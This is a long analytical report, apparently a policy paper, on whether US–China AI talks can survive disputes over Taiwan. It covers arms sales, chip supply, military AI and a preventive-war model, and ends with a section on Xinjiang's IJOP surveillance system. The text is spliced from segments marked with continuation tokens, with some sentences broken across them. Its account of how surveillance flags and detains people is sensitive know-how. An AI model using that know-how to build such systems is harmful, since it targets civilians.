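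Beijing had threatened to cancel the summit over an issue other than AI. If it had done so, the AI dialogue and the incident channel would probably have been delayed, because the two governments announced both there. Kyodo's sources did not describe any threat against the AI talks themselves, and one said that China was being cooperative and was "not hindering dialogue" with the United States.

### Why some talks survived

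The arms sales Liang lists between the November 2023 round and the July 2024 suspension total slightly more than $1 billion. Washington approved a package about ten times as large in December 2025. Beijing responded with live-fire drills but did not call off Trump's visit the following May. The size of an arms sale is therefore a poor predictor of whether talks will stop.

Whether Beijing suspends talks over Taiwan may depend more on what it expects to gain from them. By 2026 it wanted lower tariffs and an extended trade truce, and could get them only by negotiating. It stood to gain nothing comparable from the nuclear talks of 2024. The Geneva meeting on AI also fits this explanation, since it gave Chinese officials a chance to object to American chip restrictions. The meeting went ahead three weeks after Biden signed a law with $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan, and two months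 before Beijing suspended the nuclear talks.

The Lima statement suggests that the form of an agreement also affects how easily a dispute can disrupt it. Beijing agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons while it was refusing to hold nuclear consultations. Once two leaders have published a declared norm, it requires no further meetings that either could cancel. Exchanging information and agreeing on common testing standards both require officials to keep meeting. Verified limits would be even easier to disrupt, because a government that sent inspectors home over an arms sale would leave the other unable to check compliance.

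The six cases show that Beijing is willing to suspend talks on serious shared dangers, but not every time Washington arms Taiwan. We can't estimate from them how likely the next suspension is. Both suspensions happened under Biden, and the one reported threat came under Trump, whose dealings with Xi differ from Biden's in too many other ways for a useful comparison. The good record of 2026 is also ambiguous, because Trump was withholding the weapons at the time. Only a new arms sale would show whether Beijing has decided to keep AI talks separate from disputes over Taiwan.

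Official AI talks would remain vulnerable to interruption even if the dispute over Taiwan went away. Kimmel mentions two earlier crises with other causes that led to a major pullback: NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the collision between an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese jet in 2001. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) singled out new curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as the tests ahead.

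People who have taken part in official talks with China tend to be pessimistic about talks on AI. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in Track II dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software, and nuclear risk. They rated nuclear risk this highly even though Beijing had suspended arms-control talks two years earlier, perhaps because they had the Lima statement in mind. The sample was very small, at thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts, but the gap between the groups suggests that unofficial experts may underestimate how easily politics disrupts official talks.

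Beijing could become more likely to suspend AI talks if they mattered more to Washington. The Trump administration wants only a modest dialogue, so Beijing would currently gain little leverage by suspending it. The threat would carry more weight if Washington came to rely on the talks for warnings. A strong Chinese interest in keeping the talks would protect them best. Beijing already has some interest, because trade officials run the AI talks and it wants a tariff deal from the same officials. But it could still drop AI from the agenda and continue the trade talks.

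### The arms package as an American bargaining chip

American presidents can use linkage too. In May 2026, after visiting Beijing, Trump told Fox News that he was holding the $14 billion package "in abeyance" and that "it depends on China", according to Associated Press' *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). Two years earlier, the State Department had criticised China for tying arms control to arms sales. Trump was now making a similar link, by letting the sales depend on what China did.

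He didn't say what he wanted in return. The Associated Press noted that he had been urging China to import more American products and to pressure Iran, with which the United States had been at war since February. The AP did not mention AI among his aims.

Taiwan's government reacted by repeating that American policy had not changed and that US law provides for the arms sales. But William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, said Trump might be playing into one of the island's "nightmare scenarios", in which larger powers bargain over Taiwan without including it.

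Japan had similar worries, since a war over Taiwan could draw it in. Before the September summit, two senior lawmakers from Japan's ruling party told Reuters they most feared that the United States would soften its position on Taiwan in exchange for Chinese purchases of American goods. AsiaOne's *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026) reports that Tokyo wanted Trump to keep to the established diplomatic language, and cites experts who said even a small change of wording could embolden Beijing.

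In 2023, Xi asked Biden for a clear denunciation of Taiwanese independence, and Washington refused. After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua reported that Trump had told Xi the United States "does not support" independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The United States has long used this wording. Saying that it "opposes" independence would have gone further, so on the public record Trump has not made the verbal concession that Tokyo feared.

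No published account shows Trump trading support for Taiwan for Chinese concessions on AI. The closest is the Hindustan Times article, which mentions speculation that he might use the arms package to win concessions on trade and technology, but "technology" could as easily mean chips or rare earths as AI. In *At Trump-Xi meeting, Taiwan will be on back burner* (Chalfant, 2026), the news site Semafor expected Taiwan to matter less than trade and AI at the September summit, but did not report that anyone had offered to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

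Such a bargain would also have been strange, because the AI terms agreed in September require almost nothing of Beijing, and Trump himself did not want stronger ones. He had little reason to trade a $14 billion arms sale for them. The two governments may have reached a private understanding, which both would have reasons to hide, but Trump could equally have held back the package to protect the trade truce or the summit itself.

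Using the package as a bargaining chip may have favoured China. Manoj Joshi, of the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, told the Hindustan Times that Beijing can also use negotiations to delay the sale further. Beijing can bargain over the sale at every meeting until Washington approves it, after which it would be hard to withdraw. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and an approval might spoil whichever came next. After the second meeting, analysts cited in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) expected Washington to hold off for this reason.

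In August, when Republican hawks were urging Trump to approve the sale, The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026) reported the view that he might be "miscalculating" if he tried to use the sale to put pressure on Beijing. That view seems right so far. Xi has received months of delay, and Trump has announced nothing that China gave specifically in exchange.

### Where the $14 billion package stands

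There is no sign that Trump has approved the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan since he met Xi in Shenzhen. The package includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a radar with 360-degree coverage, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), an AFP report. Taiwan wants them for the T-Dome, a planned multi-layered air-defence network. Its parliament passed a $25 billion defence spending bill in May that should cover the cost.

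ABC News reports that Congress approved the arms package in January. But in August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican, still expected Trump to submit it to Congress soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). The January approval was probably the informal review that comes before a formal notification, but either way Trump has to act next.

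The administration has avoided saying that it stopped the sale. Rubio told the Senate in June that the package was under review and that "paused" was the wrong word (Taipei Times, *Taiwan arms sale under review, not ‘paused’*, 2026). In May, officials also said they were checking whether the United States had enough weapons for its war with Iran. That is a reasonable concern for a package full of air-defence missiles, and it would exist whatever Xi wanted.

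Slow manufacturing also delays American arms deliveries to Taiwan. *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026) puts Taiwan's backlog of American orders at almost $30 billion. Taiwan received the first two of its long-delayed F-16V fighters only in October 2026, and three more in early November. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence expert, told Wu and Lai that the slow supply of missiles was not political, because American factories "just can't produce so many" in a short time.

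Kuo's explanation works well for weapons that Washington has already approved, including those in the $11 billion package, which is still going ahead. It works less well for the $14 billion package, because a president can approve a sale years before the factory delivers anything, and Trump said his decision depended on China. Reuters reports without qualification that he held back approval to keep good relations with Xi and preserve the trade truce (*Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be*, AsiaOne, 2026). Low stockpiles may have made the delay easier to justify.

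Washington may split the arms package into smaller parts. A US official said in the autumn that the chances of this "have gone way up", according to eNCA, and officials in Taipei had earlier suggested that it might annoy Beijing less. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, told parliament on 6 October that he had received no information about separate batches. *Arms, chips and communiqués* also mentions reports that Trump hoped to postpone the sale until 2028 or 2029, near the end of his presidency. That delay would leave the next president to deal with most of Beijing's reaction.

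China has kept up military pressure on Taiwan. Its coast guard began patrolling off the island's east coast in June, and Taiwanese officials reported unannounced drills with more than 100 vessels in the western Pacific in the autumn. Chinese military flights near Taiwan fell from about 5,448 in 2025 to 2,401 in 2026 as of 12 November, but nobody has shown that this was in return for American restraint. Washington went ahead with the AI talks despite the patrols and drills.

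If Trump approves all or part of the package while the AI dialogue is running, that would be the first direct test of whether Beijing will suspend AI talks over Taiwan. Beijing could cancel the December summit in Miami if the approval came shortly before it. If the approval came shortly after the summit, Beijing would have several months to protest and then calm down.

### Would the incident channel survive a Taiwan crisis?

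The incident channel would be most valuable when relations were bad, which is also when one side would be most tempted not to answer. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, which called it a spy balloon and shot it down. The US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two militaries had set up for crises. Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call, and warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

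When China refused Austin's call about the balloon, it had still not resumed the military talks it suspended over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so both disputes may have contributed to the refusal. In a crisis over the island, such as a blockade, China would have stronger reasons to refuse. Answering might look weak at home, and a Chinese official might suspect that a call about a runaway AI system was an excuse to ask about something else.

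The AI channel is meant for warnings, so the comparison with 2023 is not exact. Austin wanted a conversation that Beijing apparently saw little benefit in. If American officials discovered an AI system spreading through Chinese power companies, China would be the one to suffer from not hearing about it. That gives Beijing a strong reason to keep listening even while it refuses to talk about anything else. A written notice would help, since Chinese officials could read it without agreeing to a conversation.

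Getting either government to send the warning may be harder. Governments are reluctant to admit such failures even in peacetime, and during a blockade one might well stay silent and hope to fix the problem first. This would apply to Washington as much as to Beijing, and even a line that worked perfectly would not solve it.

The channel's survival also depends heavily on whether it is separate from the dialogue. Neither government promised in its September text to keep the channel open if Beijing suspended the talks. They could add such a promise fairly easily, and agree to regular test messages so that each would know before a crisis if the other had stopped responding. With those changes, the channel would probably survive an ordinary quarrel over arms sales, because Beijing would gain little by closing it.

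During a blockade or an exchange of fire, however, the warning would have to reach military commanders quickly, and they would have to believe it. The memorandum on military crisis communication that the two governments promised in September might help, but their militaries already had a crisis line in 2023, and the Chinese side did not take the call.

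## Why Taiwan raises the stakes of the AI contest: chips, military AI and preventive war

Taiwan would make some limits on AI hard to accept even if Beijing never suspended another meeting. Its factories make most of the chips that advanced AI runs on, so each government has to consider what would happen to a limit if that supply stopped or changed hands. The island is also where American and Chinese forces are most likely to fight each other, and neither military wants to give up a weapon that might decide the war. Some analysts add that an American lead in AI could provoke a Chinese attack.

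### How far AI depends on Taiwan's chips

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production run from about 60% to more than 90%. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts its share of the most advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, at 62%, based on factory capacity in 2024. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts its share of the advanced logic chips that AI requires at about 90%. In December 2025, Semafor credited the Taiwanese company TSMC with over 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Bloomberg's figure is probably lower because it covers all leading-edge capacity, including factories that make few AI chips. The higher figures are a better guide for AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI processors, and TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's most powerful ones in Taiwan, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*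 (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025).

American production of advanced chips has grown, but from a small base. TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, and a second should start volume production of newer 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. TrendForce reports that the company's planned American investment has reached $265 billion, for ten factories and two packaging plants. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, which Taiwan has called "impossible". Lien Hsien-ming, a Taiwanese economist, expects less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026). His forecast is a share of TSMC's production, while the target is a share of American demand,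 but many of TSMC's largest customers are American, so the forecast probably falls well short of the target.

Chips made in Arizona may also still depend on Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that they had to be sent there for advanced packaging, the step that assembles them into a working processor. They thought the United States was unlikely to achieve meaningful independence before 2030.

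China depends less on Taiwan for AI, mainly because American export controls have cut off most of the supply. Its own AI chips perform worse, and its factories struggle to mass-produce them without advanced foreign machinery. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", though he was defending the restrictions at the time.

### What a blockade would do to each side

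Bloomberg Economics modelled a year-long air and sea blockade of Taiwan and a year-long war between the United States and China. The table gives its estimates of the change in economic output in the first year.

| Scenario | Taiwan | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | −12.5% | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% |
| US–China war | −40% (assumed) | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% |

Bloomberg Economics does not estimate the effect on AI computing separately, but it is fairly clear that a blockade would slow the growth of American computing power much more than that of Chinese computing power. Neither country would lose computing power on the first day, because data centres keep running when chip factories stop. But American companies would lose most of their supply of new processors, and Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of chips to run down within weeks. Chinese AI companies would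 lose any Nvidia chips they still buy under licence, but could keep buying from domestic factories as long as those had materials.

In the study's war scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%, while Chinese manufacturers face a 30% shortfall of chips. The American lead in AI would shrink, but the wider economic damage would be worse for China, whose output falls nearly three times as far as America's in a blockade. A Chinese leader would have to care a great deal about AI to accept that damage in return for a smaller American lead.

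The effect on AI would also depend on how long the blockade lasted. Bloomberg Economics assumes a year for simplicity, but thinks one side would break or lift a real blockade much sooner. If the factories survived but stood idle for lack of imported materials, they might take months to resume exports. If a war destroyed them, recovery could be far slower, since Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) estimates that building alternative supplies would take decades.

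This dependence makes a ceiling on computing power risky for both governments. If American companies bought fewer chips to comply with the ceiling and China then closed the strait, the companies could not make up the shortfall. If the agreement collapsed while the strait was open, the United States could pull ahead by ordering more chips from TSMC, which China could not do. Each government would therefore worry about what the other might do when the agreement ended. An information exchange avoids this problem because neither side gives up chips.

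The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan does help joint governance in one way, because chips are easier to count when they come from a few known factories. For this reason, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage treats the hardware supply chain as a basis for verification in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He warns that separate American and Chinese supply chains would make chips harder to count and might weaken the incentive to negotiate. More factories in Arizona and better ones in China would make Taiwan less valuable to control, but could also make an agreed limit harder to verify.

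### Military AI in a war over the island

Neither military publishes its plans for a war over Taiwan, so the public evidence shows more about what each is developing than about what it would use. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, the Chinese military is working AI into autonomous vehicles and weapons, operational planning and battlefield simulations. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reports that militaries have already used AI in recent wars to influence targeting and speed up decisions. Taiwan is also seeking an automated command system for air defence as part of the unapproved $14 billion arms package.

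Drone swarms, groups of cheap drones that coordinate with one another, would suit a war over Taiwan because both sides would run short of expensive weapons. According to the American assessment, armies cannot keep replacing their best missiles in a long, intense war, and some have made up for this with large numbers of simple weapons. A swarm too large for human pilots to steer individually needs some autonomy. So does a drone whose radio link has been jammed, because it must choose a target itself or become useless.

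Targeting software picks out ships, launchers and aircraft in satellite pictures and drone video. Decision-support software recommends to a commander what to attack, with which weapons, and in what order. A person can still approve each strike in both cases, but approval becomes a formality if the recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them.

The geography of the strait gives both militaries reason to want speed. Bloomberg Economics expects that an invasion might come with little warning and begin with massive strikes on Taiwan, and perhaps on American bases nearby. The defenders would need to sink as much of the invasion fleet as possible before it landed. American reinforcements would have to cross thousands of miles, and Beijing would want to end the campaign before they arrived.

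Suppose a rule required an officer to study every target for two minutes. Neither military would gain much over the other if both followed it, but a military that followed it alone would fire later in the hours that mattered most. Because a military can't tell beforehand whether the other will comply, a commander who expects to need speed will resist the rule even if he'd prefer that everyone followed it. Brundage thinks militaries' strong bias toward human control will slow automation for a time, but that competition will eventually make the delay intolerable.

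Commanders have military reasons for caution too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate advanced AI systems. A navy would not want missiles that an enemy could trick into attacking a ferry or the navy's own ships. Both militaries could probably accept some limits on autonomy for this reason. They would most strongly resist limits on weapons that have to act fast or may lose contact with their operators, and much of a battle in the strait would be fought under those conditions.

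### The argument that an AI lead could provoke an attack

The preventive-war argument begins with a puzzle that the American political scientist James Fearon examined in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is what Fearon called a commitment problem. A state that expects to become stronger cannot make a binding promise not to demand more once it is. Its rival may then choose preventive war, fighting now for fear of being weaker later. This can happen even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

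Applied to AI and Taiwan, the argument needs five premises:

1. A large lead in AI would let the United States defeat or coerce China.
2. Chinese leaders believe that such a lead is coming soon.
3. They would not trust an American promise to leave the advantage unused.
4. Attacking Taiwan would prevent the lead or shrink it.
5. The attack would cost China less than living with the lead.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick regard politics as the main influence on Beijing's decisions about Taiwan, but argue that AI could add a reason to attack, since an attack might both bring unification and cut off American AI companies' supply of chips. As factories outside Taiwan expand, closing the ones on the island would do less harm to American AI, so China would gain more from attacking early.

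In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give two reasons Beijing might struggle to trust an American promise. Breaking the promise might look damaging to the United States today but do it almost no harm if AI had made it vastly more powerful. American intentions could also change, through an election or because power made officials more ambitious. Patell and Guest add that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

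In the 1982 communiqué, Washington offered to reduce arms sales to Taiwan. The offer was conditional, but the record arms package of December 2025 is unlikely to have made Beijing more trusting.

#### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that control of Taiwan is worth 1 to each side and that a settlement could divide it, for example by giving Beijing some say over the island's foreign policy. China's chance of winning a war is 0.6 now but will fall to 0.2 once the United States has its AI lead. On the same scale as the value of Taiwan, the damage from war would be 0.15 for China and 0.10 for the United States.

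If China fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

If China waits, it will have to bargain with a stronger United States. Washington could then expect 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.70 from fighting, so it would concede at most the remaining 0.30 to avoid a war. That is the most China can get by waiting, so China does better by attacking now.

A lasting settlement that gave each side 0.5 would still be better than war for both, since the United States can expect only 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30 from fighting now. But once the United States had its AI lead, it could reopen that settlement and push China down to 0.30 or less. China can foresee this, so it has no reason to accept the 0.5.

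Attacking beats the best peaceful outcome whenever China's chance of winning will fall by more than both sides' combined costs of war. Here the fall is 0.40 and the combined costs are 0.25. The table shows what happens if an AI agreement keeps China's later chance of winning at 0.45, or if war costs China 0.35.

| Case | Fighting now | Waiting, at worst | Waiting, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
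| AI agreement keeps the later chance at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| War costs China 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |

Either change removes China's incentive to attack, provided that Washington is willing to concede enough later. With the agreement, waiting can yield China up to 0.55, compared with 0.45 from fighting now. With the more damaging war, fighting now yields only 0.25, compared with up to 0.30 from waiting. If Washington drove the hardest possible bargain, China would get the figures in the "at worst" column and would again do better by attacking.

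An AI agreement that only created an incident channel would leave China's later chance at 0.2, because it would not change the balance of power. Keeping the chance near 0.45 would require limits on the military use of the American AI lead that Beijing could verify, and governments find these limits the hardest to accept. Raising the cost of war is easier, and American arms for Taiwan are one way to do it. In this model, the $14 billion package makes an attack less attractive, even though Beijing might respond by suspending AI talks.

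#### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out nuclear weapons, which both countries have. A small chance of a nuclear exchange could raise the cost of war far above 0.35. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop an apparently harmless activity. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. China might reason the same way.

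In the model, the only thing China can gain by attacking is Taiwan itself. This may understate the appeal of an attack if Beijing also wants to slow American AI, because even a failed invasion might wreck the factories. But China could also try to slow American AI in ways that would be less damaging to itself than invading Taiwan. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) discusses a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A cyberattack on data centres might not work, but China would lose much less from trying it than from fighting a war.

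The model also assumes that China and the United States know their odds of winning. But AI is much harder to count than ships or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides could enter a war expecting to win. The model gives Taiwan's people no say over the settlement, which they might reject. It also treats China as one calculating person, though real leaders have their own careers and reputations to consider. Bloomberg Economics thinks a failed invasion would be catastrophic for the Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification.

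### How well the premises fit the evidence

Experts disagree about whether an AI lead would be decisive. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find China's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving China unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. This is a fair point, but it shifts the argument from AI's capabilities to Chinese leaders' beliefs about them.

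The example's most questionable assumption is that China's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Apart from AI, the military balance has been shifting in China's favor. Bloomberg Economics judges that the United States no longer has a decisive military advantage over China, which already has the world's largest navy and is on course to have a larger submarine fleet than the United States by 2030–35. If China's chance of winning is rising for these reasons, it has good reason to wait. The American AI lead would have to more than offset this improvement to lower that chance, and Beijing would have to see that happening in time to act.

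War games offer some support for the idea that losing an AI race leads to war. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman mention one game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about Taiwan, because players do not have to live through the wars they start. They also know that superintelligence is possible and that someone is about to build it, whereas the preventive-war argument depends on real leaders coming to believe this.

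American intelligence provides little support for the argument. The March 2026 threat assessment found that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. It also found that Chinese officials recognise an invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure. The factors it says Beijing would weigh include the readiness of China's military, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene. AI is not on the list, although the assessment discusses China's AI ambitions and the concentration of chipmaking at some length. The list is not presented as complete, but the analysts considered both subjects without connecting them to a Chinese decision to invade.

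Some earlier warnings sounded more urgent. Late in 2025 the Pentagon said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Both judgements can be true, because an army can prepare for a war that its leaders have not decided to start. A critic in The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) thinks the agencies understated China's strategy towards the island. A more serious limitation for this argument is that the assessment deals mainly with the coming year. If American AI gave Beijing a reason to attack in 2029, the assessment might not reflect it.

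The weakest part of the case is the evidence about Chinese thinking. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote Chinese executives on the shortage of chips, but no Chinese official or strategist who connects AI with the timing of an attack. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether Xi thinks human-level AI is imminent, and that China seems more interested in practical applications such as robotics. In *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025), Brundage and Grace Werner similarly thought that Beijing did not yet see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, but warned that it might speed up plans to invade Taiwan if that changed. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were racing to superintelligence. These are outsiders' readings of a secretive government, so they cannot rule out that it privately fears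 American AI.

One piece of Chinese evidence does support the argument. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they still do, an advance by a private American laboratory could alarm Beijing even if the US government had no part in it.

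China's behaviour in the chip market, however, suggests that it does not fear falling hopelessly behind within a few years. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that it could buy under licence. A government with that fear would presumably buy every one it could get. Beijing may be protecting its own chipmakers or avoiding dependence on a supplier that Washington controls, but either policy suggests that it expects to have time.

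Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for preventive war over AI as capable as humans across most tasks, and concluded that the probability was low in absolute terms. They also found that a country would be more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on this AI than to prevent a rival's, which makes the leading country the likelier attacker. With the United States ahead in the present contest, Beijing would have at least as much reason to worry about an American strike on its AI programme as Washington has to worry about an attack on Taiwan's chip factories, which is the danger more often discussed.

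On this evidence, an AI lead is unlikely to cause a war over Taiwan by itself. It could matter more in a crisis with another cause, such as a move by Taipei that Beijing saw as a step towards independence. A leader already close to ordering a blockade might count the damage to American AI as a further benefit. Even this smaller effect would make limits on AI harder to negotiate, because each government would have to consider how an agreement might change the other's incentives in the next crisis.

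### Shared danger as a reason to agree on human control

The danger of a war over Taiwan can also be an argument for limits on military AI. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other so fast that serious harm occurs before anyone can intervene. He takes the name from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Around Taiwan, a flash war might begin if a Chinese patrol drone flew too close to a ship and the ship's defences classified the approach as an attack and fired. Other Chinese drones would then respond. Neither government would have chosen the fight, and leaders would not have had the time they usually have to telephone each other and work out what happened.

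Brundage lists human oversight among the areas where the two countries could find common ground, since neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. American intelligence agencies agree in general terms, calling it essential in their 2026 assessment that humans keep control of the machines. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* extends the idea to the wider contest by proposing mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats to attack each other's AI projects.

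The Cold War gives this view some support, because Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, but it is discouraging that they needed the crisis first. If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi reached their Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military action without such a crisis. The dispute over Taiwan did not prevent the understanding, and fear of a war there may have helped, although neither government has given that as a reason.

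The understanding would do little about a flash war, however, because such a war would start with something much smaller than a major operation. A more useful rule for the strait would require a person to approve any shot by an uncrewed vehicle while the two countries were at peace, except to defend against incoming missiles.

Such a rule would restrict the two militaries much less than a limit that applied in wartime. A drone on patrol rarely needs to fire within seconds, so it can usually wait for an officer's decision, and the officer might prevent a war. The reasons for resisting human control become strong only after fighting starts. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on a peacetime rule while each kept its autonomous weapons for a war. But they would have to agree on when peacetime ends, which would be hard if China imposed a blockade and called it a customs inspection.

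## How AI is used to monitor Uyghurs, and how this is known

Taiwan complicates AI governance mainly because of a possible future war, whereas police in Xinjiang have already used data and software against civilians for about a decade. The best evidence concerns the police's flagging system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), and most of the leaked files about it date from 2017 to 2019. They describe a system that relied less on AI than its reputation suggests, since much of it was a very large database that generated alerts.

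### What the authorities collect

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 study of a police app, describes how machines gather part of the data. Cameras film streets and entrances, and some can recognise faces or have night vision. Wi-Fi sniffers record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. People show an identity card or their face at checkpoints, some of which have "data doors" that also read identifying numbers from phones without the owners' knowledge. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. The study also found signs that the IJOP receives records of electricity use and parcel deliveries.

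Officials gather much of the rest in person. From 2014 the government sent 200,000 of them to visit households regularly, and from 2016 it paired officials with families. By early 2018 they were spending at least five days every two months in people's homes, according to OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang. Beijing describes these pairings as friendships and says they involve 1.1 million officials and 1.6 million residents. People who had received these visits told the UN office that they could not refuse them. One woman, whose husband was in detention, said the visitors ate with the family and stayed while she did homework with her children.

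Visiting officials type what they learn into apps. The fields in the police app include a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, bank account, car colour and relatives. Police also search phones. One woman told Human Rights Watch that the authorities took her husband to a political education camp shortly after finding WhatsApp on his phone. The authorities also collect biometric data from residents, such as DNA and iris scans, and voice recordings from passport applicants. The police can link all of this through a person's identity card number.

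### How the IJOP flags a person

The IJOP searches the linked records for people who depart from what the police consider normal. The circumstances that produce an alert include:

- using a phone, car or identity card registered to someone else;
- using an unusual amount of electricity;
- going "off-grid", when the system loses track of a person's phone, card or vehicle;
- moving out of one's registered area, or staying abroad "too long";
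- having a relative who has done certain of these things, or who has simply got a new phone number.

The system sends the alert to an official's phone as an "investigative mission". The official questions the person or their relatives and picks an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use, the choices include new appliances, renovation work and being a farmer. The official then records whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

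Police can act faster at checkpoints because they are already there. When the system recognises someone on its lists, it can instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an immediate arrest. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall about a week after leaving a detention centre. The police told him to avoid public places, and when he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer agreed that this would be better.

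### Four phone calls

In March 2017 a woman in Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch (2020), which calls her Ms. T, found her on a leaked list of detainees. The list gives the length of each call to the second, so the authorities evidently had her phone records. The IJOP flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". The police app has a similar category, people "linked to those abroad", and prompts officials to investigate the relationship.

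Police interrogated Ms. T and asked specifically about her sister, who lives abroad. Officials sent Ms. T to a political education camp. Prosecutors and courts seem to have had no part in such detentions, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest. When Human Rights Watch called the foreign number, the sister answered. She had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory and going home only at weekends, and she believed this was against Ms. T's will. The factory work is the least certain part of the account because the sister heard about it secondhand.

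A clerk with the phone records and a list of foreign numbers could have found Ms. T without AI. Software makes it possible to check every phone in the region, which clerks could not have done.

### Rules, databases and machine learning

A rule-based program follows instructions written by people, such as to send an officer if the person driving a car is not its registered owner. In machine learning, developers train a program on many examples, such as photographs of faces, and it learns to tell them apart without written rules. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP seemed to run on simple rules and might be less sophisticated than officials claimed, but it could not establish whether the central computers also used more advanced methods.

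| Tool | What it does | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol station check | Compares the buyer's identity with the car's registration | No |
| Phone or card check at a checkpoint | Looks for a number on a watch list | No |
| Electricity alert | Compares consumption with a "normal" level | Unknown, but a fixed threshold would be enough |
| Face recognition | Compares a camera image with stored photographs | Yes |
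| Uyghur face detection | Guesses from a face whether someone is Uyghur | Yes |
| Uyghur-language opinion monitoring | Sorts online posts by topic and sentiment | Yes, but researchers are still developing it |

Machine learning therefore matters most for turning pictures, sound and text into entries that a database can use. A ban on AI policing would not have protected Ms. T. if it did not also cover ordinary databases.

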